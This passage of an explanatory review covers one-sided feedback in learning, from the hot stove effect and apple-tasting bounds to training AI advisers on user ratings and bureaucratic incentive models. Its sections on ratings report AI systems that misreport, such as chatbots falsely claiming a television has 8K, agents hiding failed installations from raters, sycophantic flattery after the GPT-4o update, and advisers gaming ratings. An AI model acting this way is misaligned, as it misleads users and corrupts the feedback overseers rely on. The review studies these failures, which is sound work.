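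These learners are unbiased in the sense that their beliefs average out correctly over all the options they might have faced, but biased in the sense that most of them underestimate. They can also be biased in a third sense, unrelated to the hot stove effect. If an option's true value is 5 and a learner expected something near 0, a few noisy results will move her belief only part of the way, so it will tend to be too low even if she takes a fixed number of samples. For anyone consulting several advisers, it matters most that the majority underestimate. A vote among the 600 learners would go two to one against the options, whereas an average that accounted for their confidence would be correct.

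*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, applies the same reasoning to mistrust. Someone who underestimates how trustworthy strangers are will avoid dealing with them, and so will seldom discover the mistake. This can explain lasting mistrust without any psychological quirk, although people may have such quirks as well.

### Apple tasting and the value of exploring

Computer scientists have asked how well any learner could do when it sees only one kind of mistake. In the formal version of apple tasting, the learner faces T cases one after another:

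1. A case arrives. The learner sees its features but not its true label, which is 1 for a good apple and 0 for a rotten one.
2. The learner predicts 1 (and tastes the apple) or 0 (and discards it).
3. If it predicted 1, it sees the true label. If it predicted 0, it sees nothing.
4. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, whether or not the learner saw it.

A learner that starts by predicting 0 (rotten) for every apple never gets evidence that it should change, and it is wrong about every good apple. To do better, it has to explore, which means tasting some apples it would otherwise reject as rotten.

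Helmbold and colleagues found a general recipe for this in 2000, which *Apple Tasting* restates and proves. Take any learner designed for full feedback, and suppose that with full feedback it would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. Follow its predictions, except that whenever it says 0, overrule it with probability √(M₋ / T) and taste the apple anyway. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

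M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

Suppose T is 10,000, M₊ is 5 and M₋ is 4. The learner overrules itself 2% of the time, so it tastes at most about 200 apples against its own judgment. It also has up to four errors about good apples to discover, and it misses about 50 good apples before each discovery, or 200 in all. The total is at most 405 mistakes, compared with 9 under full feedback. Overruling itself 10% of the time would cut the missed apples to about 40 but could waste 1,000 tastings. Overruling itself 0.2% of the time would waste only 20 tastings but could miss 2,000 good apples.

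The square root comes from a tradeoff between wasted tastings and missed good apples. Suppose there are 100 apples of each of 100 varieties, and at most one variety is good. A learner willing to taste j varieties wastes j tastings if none is good. If one variety is good, chosen at random, the learner can expect to miss at least 100 − j good apples. Whatever j is, one of these two numbers is at least 50, which is half the square root of the 10,000 apples. With full feedback, the learner could make at most one mistake, because the first good apple would reveal its variety even if the learner had discarded it.

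*Apple Tasting* proves that when some rule in a known set labels every case correctly, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow in only three ways as T increases:

- It can stay below a fixed limit. This happens if exactly one variety is rotten, since the learner can taste everything and make one mistake. It also happens with any finite list of candidate rules. The learner tastes an apple whenever any surviving rule says it is good, and each rotten apple eliminates at least one rule.
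- It can grow like √T, as it does when exactly one variety is good and there is no limit on the number of varieties. The share of cases in which the learner is wrong still shrinks towards zero.
- It can grow like T, so that the learner never improves much. This happens only when the set of rules is so rich that full feedback would not help either.

Results of advice are noisier than this, since a person well suited to freelancing can still have a bad year. When no rule is always right, researchers count regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the set. Even with full feedback, worst-case regret grows like √T, where T is the number of cases, and one-sided feedback adds at most a slowly growing factor. This guarantee applies to a learner that keeps exploring by tasting every apple with some minimum probability, about 1.5% for 100 candidate rules and 10,000 cases.

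A learner can also explore without randomness. When only one variety is good, it can count how many apples of each variety it has discarded and taste one when the count reaches √T, where T is the total number of apples. For 10,000 apples, this gives at most 201 mistakes. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that learning without randomness is possible whenever learning with full feedback is. The number of mistakes grows at most like √(T log T), compared with √T for learners that use randomness. The difference is larger if even the best rule makes k mistakes. For the harder sets of rules, ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that uses randomness makes about k + √T mistakes, and a deterministic one makes about √(k × T). With k = 100 and T = 10,000, those formulas give 200 and 1,000 mistakes.

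A learner that can choose which case to judge next sometimes makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose apples are good above some unknown level of ripeness. If an opponent chooses the order, it can keep presenting apples near the boundary, and the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of cases. A learner that chooses the order can start with the ripest apple and work downwards, then discard all the rest once it finds a rotten one. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* shows that the mistakes of such learners have four possible growth rates instead of three. The new rate is no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. The paper's example is a company deciding which applicants to interview. Choosing the order doesn't help with the 100 varieties, though, because a rotten apple of one variety reveals very little about the others. An adviser also usually can't choose who asks next.

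It makes sense for a learner to explore most where it is least sure. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) studied a method called Thompson sampling. One of their examples is a bank that finds out whether a card payment was fraudulent only by investigating it. The learner assigns a probability to each rule that might be true, draws one rule at random according to those probabilities, and acts on it. If it puts the chance that investigating a payment is the better choice at 10%, it investigates 10% of the time, and less often if the evidence turns against investigating. In their simulations, a practical version of Thompson sampling did better than earlier methods.

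These results are for the worst possible sequence of cases, which is probably too pessimistic for advice, since most users are not trying to trick the adviser. They are too optimistic in another way, because tasting an apple shows whether discarding it would have been right, whereas Ines's year shows the outcome of only one of her two options. Her adviser has to learn about the two options from different people, and each person's result is weak evidence about anyone else's.

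### When people see both results

The hot stove effect suggests a simple remedy, which is to show learners the results of the options they didn't choose. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, tested this with 525 people. Each chose 100 times between a safe button, which always paid 250 points, and a risky one, which paid 500 or nothing. For some, the chance of winning 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%, so that the risky button became the better choice halfway through. For others it fell from 100%, so that they should have switched to the safe button halfway through. Some people saw only the result of the button they pressed, and others saw both. In the second half, people chose the better button this often:

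| What people saw | Risky button improving | Risky button getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the chosen button only | 44% | 67% |
| Results of both buttons | 52% | 64% |

People were slower to adopt an option that was getting better than to abandon one that was getting worse. Showing them both results narrowed this gap from 23 percentage points to 12, so missing feedback seems to explain about half of it in this experiment. If the hot stove effect were the whole explanation, the gap would have closed. In a third version, where the risky button always had a 50% chance of paying, people chose it 38% of the time when they saw one result and 44% when they saw both. The hot stove effect predicts this difference, though it is small.

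Part of the remaining gap may come from how people treat the extra information. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which 20 people also saw what the other option would have paid, and they tended to disregard results suggesting that they had chosen wrongly. The sample is small, but if this is common, an adviser could show its users excellent evidence about the option they rejected and still change few minds.

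A false belief can also persist when no bad experience caused it. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, 12 came from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to associate the more familiar bag with the more common colour. They then made 84 draws of their own. In one experiment, 300 people could only win points or stay level, and the false belief had nearly disappeared by the end. In a second, 301 people could only lose points or stay level. When losses were rare, they still believed at the end that the bags differed, by about 7 percentage points. The belief faded when losses were common, apparently because people kept switching bags.

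The comparison between winning and losing is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers ran the two experiments separately and the corresponding figure in the first was 4 points, not far from 7. The result for rare losses is more useful here, because an adviser whose usual recommendation mostly turns out fine is in a similar situation. If nearly everyone who stays in their job has a tolerable year, the adviser has little reason to find out whether leaving would have been better.

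Language models sometimes learn from results within a conversation, and they may not make the same errors as people. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave repeated choices to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. After a large loss, the models avoided the risky option in the next round, then mostly went back to it. This is almost the opposite of the hot stove effect, but the models always saw the results of both options, so the study doesn't show what they would do if they saw only one. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), models learned more from results that supported their earlier choices than from results that contradicted them. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that agents built on GPT models tended to form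 rules from early results and stick to them, whereas those built on Llama kept adjusting to recent results. Agents that settle on rules early seem more likely to give up on a good option after an unlucky start.

### Who pays for exploration

In apple tasting, the learner bears the harm of its own exploration, but when an AI adviser explores, its users bear it. If a system overruled its own judgment 2% of the time, 200 of every 10,000 users could receive advice that its own judgment rated as worse for them. As the number of users grows, the recipe of Helmbold and colleagues calls for exploring on a smaller share of them but a larger total number. For a million users and the same M₋ of 4, the share falls to 0.2%, which is 2,000 people.

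In theory, there is a strong case for recommending an option even after a discouraging result. Suppose the option is either good for everyone (+1) or bad for everyone (−1), the adviser now puts its value at −1/3, and one more try would show which it is. The next client can expect to lose a third of a point by trying it. But there is a one-in-three chance that the option is good, and then every later client gains a point. With ten later clients, the expected gain is 3.3 points, ten times the expected loss. Someone who faced the same choice repeatedly would gladly risk the early loss, because she would get the later gains herself. But Ines will decide only once whether to leave this job, so the gains would go to strangers.

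If the adviser doesn't tell her, it is also deceiving her, because she asked what would be best for her and will assume that it answered that question. It could tell her that there is little evidence about the option and that trying it would help others. Some people would agree to try it, as volunteers in medical trials do, but many would reasonably prefer the option that looks better.

Refusing to explore can also do harm. In the example, if the option was good, each of the ten later clients would miss out on a point. They would never know, whereas a client who had a bad year after an exploratory recommendation might well complain. A developer that responds to complaints will therefore explore too little, for the same reason that it favours the quieter option.

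One compromise is for the adviser to explore only when it is nearly indifferent between the options, so that nobody gives up much. This works if the adviser tracks its uncertainty. The hasty learner who quit after a single −10 does not, so she rates the risky option ten points worse than the safe one and would not try it again under this rule. A Bayesian learner would account for how little evidence one result provides. Even so, the compromise can't correct a mistaken belief that is both confident and about something dangerous. An adviser that wrongly believes two medicines are deadly in combination should not test this on a user, however many later patients would benefit. The correction has to come from laboratory work or supervised trials.

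Unlike apple tasters, advisers can learn from people who reject their advice, as up to a quarter may have done in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. If an adviser recommends staying and some people leave anyway, their experience could show that leaving is better than the adviser thought, without the adviser having to give anyone advice it believed was worse. But someone would have to ask them how it went, and because they chose to leave, their results could make leaving look better than it would be for the people who stayed.

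## Training on users' ratings of advice

Following up with people takes months, so developers more often ask for a rating as soon as the conversation ends. If Ines reads a thoughtful case for staying in her job and clicks thumbs-up, her rating reflects how she expects staying to turn out and how much she liked the conversation.

### Forecasts that the adviser can change

The AI adviser supplies some of the information behind each user's forecast of how its advice will turn out, so errors in those forecasts need not cancel out over thousands of ratings, as random errors would tend to. The adviser can earn a higher rating by recommending a better option or by making the same option sound better, and training on ratings rewards both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody tries to raise it.

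*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people rate an unfinished course of action by where they expect it to lead. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as if they were rewards for something that had already happened.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem as a gap between two values. Let s stand for the relevant facts about the world and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the benefit she can expect if the facts are s and she acts as someone in state z would. Then

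foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

Both sums run over all possible facts. In the first, b(s | z) is the probability that the user assigns to s after the conversation. In the second, P(s) comes from a separate model of the world that is not given the conversation. The adviser can therefore raise the foresight value by changing either what she does or what she believes will follow, but can raise the hindsight value only by changing what she does.

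Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot has no information about the resolution of one cheap set, and only one in five such sets has 8K. Buying it is worth +1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the chatbot tells her | Her belief that it has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
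| It has 8K | 90% | Buys it | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Only one in five such sets has it | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on immediate ratings, which track the foresight value, favours the false claim. Training on the hindsight value favours the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach the ideal as the rater sees more of the consequences, as long as later consequences count for less. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit in any period can vary by at most D, the periods after the Nth can change a comparison by at most γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ). With monthly periods, γ = 0.9 and D = 1, all periods together can change a comparison by at most 10 points. At N = 0, which is how Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF, later periods can still change it by up to 9 points. That limit falls to about 2.5 points after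 a year and 0.2 after three years. A developer who surveys users a month after a career change has therefore seen very little of what matters, unless the users are unusually impatient.

### Simulating the outcome before asking

Waiting three years for each rating is impractical, and letting people suffer bad advice in order to collect ratings would be hard to defend. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It works as follows:

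1. A simulated customer, played by a large language model, asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a table of each option's price and eight other features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the options or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a model of the world simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television really has 8K.
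4. The simulated customer compares this experience with one from a second shop and picks the more satisfying.
5. An algorithm uses thousands of these choices to adjust the chatbot, as in ordinary RLHF.

For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots without the third step, so the simulated customer judged only the conversations. They did this for chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each. A customer might insist on a restaurant that serves fresh pasta, or a course that offers a certificate.

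The researchers knew every option's features, so they could calculate how well each customer had really done. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and the second 0.77.

In the shopping simulations, one small chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average true utility was −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K, although its table gave no resolution for that set. The hindsight version recommended the cheapest television known to have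 8K. For restaurant and course advice, satisfaction also rose during training on immediate ratings while true utility fell.

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots by randomly assigning 200 people to one or the other. Each person received a requirement for the product, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

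| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots and might have released the worse one. The developer also could not have used those ratings to pick out the ordinary chatbot's better conversations, because its ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility. The hindsight chatbot's immediate ratings did correlate clearly with true utility, presumably because people who hear the truth can make better forecasts.

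This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the setting made hindsight unusually easy to provide. Participants didn't spend their own money or take a television home. The researchers set the requirement, and the whole task took about five minutes. Hindsight meant learning one more fact, which was enough to show whether the purchase had been a mistake. Even a year in a job seldom shows whether taking it was a mistake.

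### Customers who buy nothing

Non-buyers in this study learned nothing new before giving their second rating. They also had nothing to return, so the regret rate could not include regret about missing a good product. The outcome of not buying was set by convention, like the score of 0 that Wei's lender receives for refusing a loan.

The scoring rules imply that a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would have had a true utility of 0, higher than the ordinary chatbot's −0.16, and no customer would have returned anything. The hindsight chatbot did not talk every customer out of buying. Its average score was 0.43, and since no purchase can score more than 1, at least 43% of its customers bought something suitable.

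A milder tilt is more plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer collects hindsight ratings from real shoppers. Those who bought something suitable give 4.5, those who bought something unsuitable give 1.5, and those who bought nothing give 3.7 for a pleasant chat. If a product has probability p of being suitable, recommending it earns a higher average rating than discouraging the purchase when

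4.5p + 1.5(1 − p) > 3.7

which means that p must be above about 0.73. But if a suitable purchase is worth +1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5. Take 100 customers for whom p is 0.7. If they all buy, 70 gain a point and 30 lose one, for a total gain of 40. Their average rating would be 3.6, though, so a chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to talk them out of it.

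The chatbot could also learn to flatter people about their decisions not to buy. If it tells non-buyers that they were lucky to avoid the product and they raise their rating to 4.2, p has to exceed 0.9 before a recommendation earns a higher expected rating than advising against the purchase. Hindsight removes the reward for falsely praising a product that the customer buys, because she will find out, but it doesn't remove the reward for falsely criticizing a product that she doesn't buy.

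The ratings are distorted because users who don't buy can't see what they lost by passing up a good purchase. The score of 0 for buying nothing doesn't cause the distortion. A good purchase scores 1 point more, so anyone who could see the true scores would notice the loss.

Liang and colleagues' training method offers some protection, because their simulated customer compares two shops. If one chatbot discourages a purchase and the other recommends a product that turns out to be suitable, the customer can see that the first chatbot's advice would have made her miss a good purchase. A customer who prefers a good purchase to none, and none to a bad one, would choose the recommending chatbot with probability p, so the threshold would be 0.5 again. The protection fails when both conversations end without a purchase. A developer who collects ratings from real people can't use this comparison either,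 since Ines can't live the same year twice, following a different adviser each time.

Buyers can also miss flaws in the advice they get. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950, but the hindsight chatbot mentioned only the $950 model and described it as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and was content because it had adjustable racks. She would have had no reason to complain about the extra $180 unless someone showed her the cheaper model.

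This failure occurred with what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, in which the rater learns only limited information about the outcome. They also tried oracle hindsight, in which the rater sees full information about all the options. In their simulations, partial hindsight greatly reduced the gap between ratings and true utility, and oracle hindsight made the two match closely.

Oracle hindsight would also repair the example above. A non-buyer who learned that the product was suitable might give 1.5, and one who learned that it was unsuitable might give 4.5. Recommending it would then earn a higher average rating when

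4.5p + 1.5(1 − p) > 1.5p + 4.5(1 − p)

which is true exactly when p is above 0.5.

A shop could cheaply give television buyers oracle hindsight by sending every customer the full specifications a week later. Oracle hindsight for Ines would require both Y(stay) and Y(leave), but follow-up can reveal only the outcome of the option she chose. Only a simulator can show a rater both, so its accuracy matters much more in her case than in the shopper's.

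### How good the simulator has to be

One objection is that simulated outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator. If a language model could reliably predict how Ines's year would go after each choice, she could ask it directly. If it can't, training on its predictions may teach the adviser the same mistakes.

Liang and colleagues reply that a simulator can be inaccurate and still useful, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading them. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. They also compared their simulated customer with real people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people. Its preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its decisions about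 what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) supports this reply in a harder setting. The researchers trained a model on simulated psychiatric interviews, and its improvement persisted when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. The simulator was less useful for measurement. It correctly predicted the direction of training's effect in every clinical category but not the size, and it could not identify the scenarios in which one model did better than another.

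The reply is convincing about lying but less so about bad advice. Suppose that Ines would score 4 if she stayed and 3 if she left, but the simulator predicts 5 for leaving. The chatbot can't change that prediction by exaggerating how good the new job is, but training will still reward it for persuading her to leave. It would then sincerely give the same wrong advice to everyone about whom the simulator makes this error.

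Such errors are likely because a simulator of careers has to learn from people who chose whether to stay or leave, and those who stay usually differ from those who leave. In the shopping experiments, by contrast, the researchers could check each simulated outcome because they had written down every product's features in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a language model may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages.

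### Raters who see only part of what happened

An earlier theory deals with a related problem, in which the rater can't see everything the AI system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer and can hide the error message if an installation fails. A user who sees no message has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she is too trusting, RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors.

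In their model, the rater scores what she sees according to what she believes lies behind it. Standard RLHF then maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to her, which may differ from how good it is. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent makes raters overestimate its work by more than the best possible agent would, and so looks better than that agent.
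- Overjustification: the agent makes raters underestimate its work by less than they would underestimate the best agent's, but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

They prove that when raters' observations follow predictably from what happened, an agent that looks best without being best must make raters overestimate its work more than they overestimate the best agent's, underestimate it less, or both. Suppose the best agent's work is worth 6 and looks worth 5, while another agent's work is worth 4 and looks worth 7. The second agent looks better and is worse, so the difference between appearance and worth must be larger for it, and here it is +3 rather than −1. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so it can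 be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

An AI adviser trained on users' ratings might tell a patient that it had checked for interactions between her medicines when it had checked only some of them. It might also bury a simple answer under two pages of references because visible effort impresses raters.

Developers can try to correct for what raters can't see by modelling the raters' beliefs. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simple test cases, while standard RLHF failed in all four. But Lang and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs. If two histories always look the same to a rater, her choices show only how she values the mixture of the two, not how she values each one.

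*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, proves that even an assistant that fully shares the user's goals may sometimes have reason to show her less information. For example, if she makes more mistakes when she weighs forty facts than when she weighs five, leaving out the other thirty-five may help her. A developer therefore can't just penalise every omission, and would have to work out which ones helped.

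Liang and colleagues stress that their problem is different from that of Lang and colleagues, who count only the benefit within the interaction and not what the user does afterwards. The two problems can occur together, as when a patient doesn't know which studies the adviser ignored and can't yet know whether the tablets will work.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT is a large real example of the effect ratings can have. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

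The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released the update.

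The trial could not have been much of a safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the training. A model that had learned to please people in the moment was bound to do well. An evaluator needs a measure that the training has not already raised, and OpenAI did not test for flattery before release.

OpenAI's account leaves open whether the clicks alone caused the problem. The company had changed several things at once, each of which looked beneficial when tested separately, and it found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI did not report what happened to people who acted on the advice. It withdrew the update because the tone was wrong, which anyone can notice by reading a few replies. If the update had made the model slightly too likely to recommend leaving a job, without changing its tone, OpenAI probably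 would not have noticed in four days of monitoring.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help more with advice that people come to regret than with advice whose harm they never discover.

### Ratings and later regret

Several studies from 2026 compare what people think of advice at the time with what they think or do later. In the largest, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had chosen to rate. They looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than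 average.

Some transcripts also contained signs that harm had occurred, and their ratings depended on the kind of harm. When people had acted on Claude's words in ways that conflicted with their own values, ratings were well below average. These people often expressed regret. For example, someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average when people had adopted false beliefs, since most of them still held the belief and saw no reason to complain.

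Thumbs-up data therefore seem to penalise the mistakes that users notice quickly and reward some that they don't. The researchers must have missed some of the quickly noticed mistakes too, because they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who regretted a message a week later would look satisfied in the data. The comparison also can't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

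Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which is another name for a reward model. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and had the preference model pick the best reply to each. This did not much change how common it was for replies to take over the user's judgment. A reward model trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness may avoid the worst effects of training on raw clicks, but this one did not correct the problem.

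Smaller studies have asked people to rate the same advice twice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings after acting on a model's answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) asked people how likely they were to recommend a goal-setting chatbot. Their ratings were 0.86 standard deviations higher than the control group's after the first session, but only 0.32 higher two weeks later. The study also found that the chatbot helped people make progress towards their goals, so a drop in ratings doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

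Even a second rating would miss some harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with different AI advisers or with none. People whose adviser always took their side found the conversations more helpful than people with a neutral adviser did, and were more inclined to follow its advice. By the end they were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. But no individual user could have reported the difference, because detecting it required a comparison group.

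High ratings also don't show that advice had any effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026), people made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. They considered the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. Advice can also keep its influence when people trust the adviser less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but they remained just as convinced that they had been right and were no more willing to make amends.

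Hindsight ratings still measure outcomes rather than effects, and they may also depend on what the user expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people who had worked on tasks with a language model changed their opinion of it according to whether it met their expectations. How well they had done the tasks did not predict the change. If ratings of advice work the same way, an adviser could raise its hindsight ratings by promising less. For example, Ines might be pleased with a year she scored 4 out of 10 if the adviser had told her to expect a 2.

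## When an adviser is judged by its visible record

An adviser that learns honestly can still go wrong if it sees only some of its mistakes. Rewarding it for a clean record can make the errors worse, because the record also improves when mistakes shift to cases where nobody sees them. This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer that tries ten versions of an AI system and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints may be keeping the version with the best advice or the one whose bad advice is hardest to notice. Economists studied the same problem in police forces, tax offices and regulators long before people took advice from chatbots.

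### Clients who complain only when they lose

A police officer who arrests an innocent man can expect a complaint, but a burglar she lets go won't report her mistake. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, models this difference. An official decides whether to give a client something he wants, such as a visa, a welfare payment or his freedom. Half of all clients should get it, and the official judges correctly with probability q. The client knows whether he should get it but wants it either way, so he complains only when she wrongly refuses. Her agency can investigate any case, and it penalises her if it finds that she was wrong.

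Suppose she believes that she should refuse a client. If she does, there is a probability of 1 − q that she is wrong and he complains. If she gives in, she is probably making a mistake, but the agency will discover it only by checking a case that nobody complained about. Refusing honestly is the safer choice for her only if

(1 − q) × c ≤ q × s

where c is the share of complaints that the agency investigates and s is the share of silent cases that it checks, meaning those in which the client got what he wanted. If she is right 80% of the time and the agency investigates every complaint, it must also check at least 25% of the silent cases. If she is right only 60% of the time, it must check 67% of them.

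Most of those checks find nothing wrong, so individually they are poor value. In Prendergast's main example, the cost of investigating rises with the square of the share investigated. An agency that weighed this cost only against the mistakes it expected to find would investigate every complaint and check a share 1 − q of the silent cases. For the official who is right 80% of the time, that is 20%, which is less than the 25% needed to keep her honest, so she would do better by giving clients what they want. The share checked is too small at every accuracy below 100%, because 1 − q is smaller than (1 − q) / q.

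Prendergast showed that an agency that wants careful and honest officials should then ignore some complaints that it knows to be justified, and check more silent cases than seems worthwhile. With these costs, the formulas give the following shares:

| Official's accuracy | Complaints investigated if officials were always honest | Complaints investigated to keep them honest | Silent cases checked if officials were always honest | Silent cases checked to keep them honest |
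|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 79% | 40% | 53% |
| 80% | 100% | 95% | 20% | 24% |

At 60% accuracy, the agency must investigate 42% of all cases instead of 40% to keep officials honest, yet it corrects only 26 mistakes per 100 decisions instead of 28. It also ignores justified complaints about bad officials more often than those about good ones, because an official who is often wrong has more to fear from complaints and is more tempted to give in. These results are theoretical, and Prendergast supports them with anecdotes, such as a press report that American tax auditors became timid after Congress tightened oversight of them.

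Some users of AI systems resemble these clients. A man with a cold may want antibiotics whether or not he should have them, since any harm from resistant bacteria falls mostly on other people. Ines is different because she and a well-meaning developer both want a good decision. In an earlier paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), Prendergast found that feedback from clients like her improves decisions, and that it helps if they know more. Unlike the burglar, who knowingly keeps quiet about a mistake, Ines keeps quiet about bad advice because she doesn't recognise it.

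Checking silent cases also helps less with advice like Ines's. In the model, a successful investigation reveals the right decision, but a developer who investigated her case would still not know Y(leave) and could judge only whether the advice was sensible given the facts available.

### Regulators who avoid criticism

Prendergast's official fears a penalty, but a wish to look competent can have a similar effect, as Leaver showed in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007; journal version 2009). Her example is a regulator who controls electricity prices. The regulator should open a review to cut prices if the company's costs have fallen, and leave prices alone if they have risen. The company complains publicly if she opens a review by mistake, but says nothing if she mistakenly leaves prices alone, since it keeps the extra money.

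Suppose that half of all regulators are able and judge costs correctly 90% of the time, while the other half manage only 60%. Each regulator knows which kind she is, but future employers do not. If employers assume that every regulator follows her evidence, they will draw these conclusions:

| What employers see | Probability that she is able |
|---|---|
| A tough decision that was right | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% |
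| A tough decision that was wrong | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% |
| A generous decision, right or wrong | 50% |

A less able regulator who sees evidence of falling costs can expect a reputation of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% if she is tough, and 50% if she is generous. An able regulator who sees the same evidence can expect 56% if she is tough, so she has no reason to be generous against her evidence. If reputation matters enough to the less able regulator, she will sometimes do so. She won't always do so, because then only able regulators would ever be tough, and a single tough decision would convince everybody that she was able.

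In the model, the bias disappears if employers learn about both kinds of mistake or about neither, so publicizing only one kind can be worse than publicizing none. If they learn about both, being generous against the evidence leaves the less able regulator with an expected reputation of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%, which is worse than the 44% from being tough. If they learn about neither, her reputation is 50% whatever she does, so she has no reason to act against her own judgment.

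Leaver tested the theory on US state commissions that regulate electricity companies. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should care more about their reputations. She therefore expected commissions with longer terms to open more reviews when companies' costs were falling. Under the rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favour, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because they give companies and regulators more time to build a corrupt relationship.

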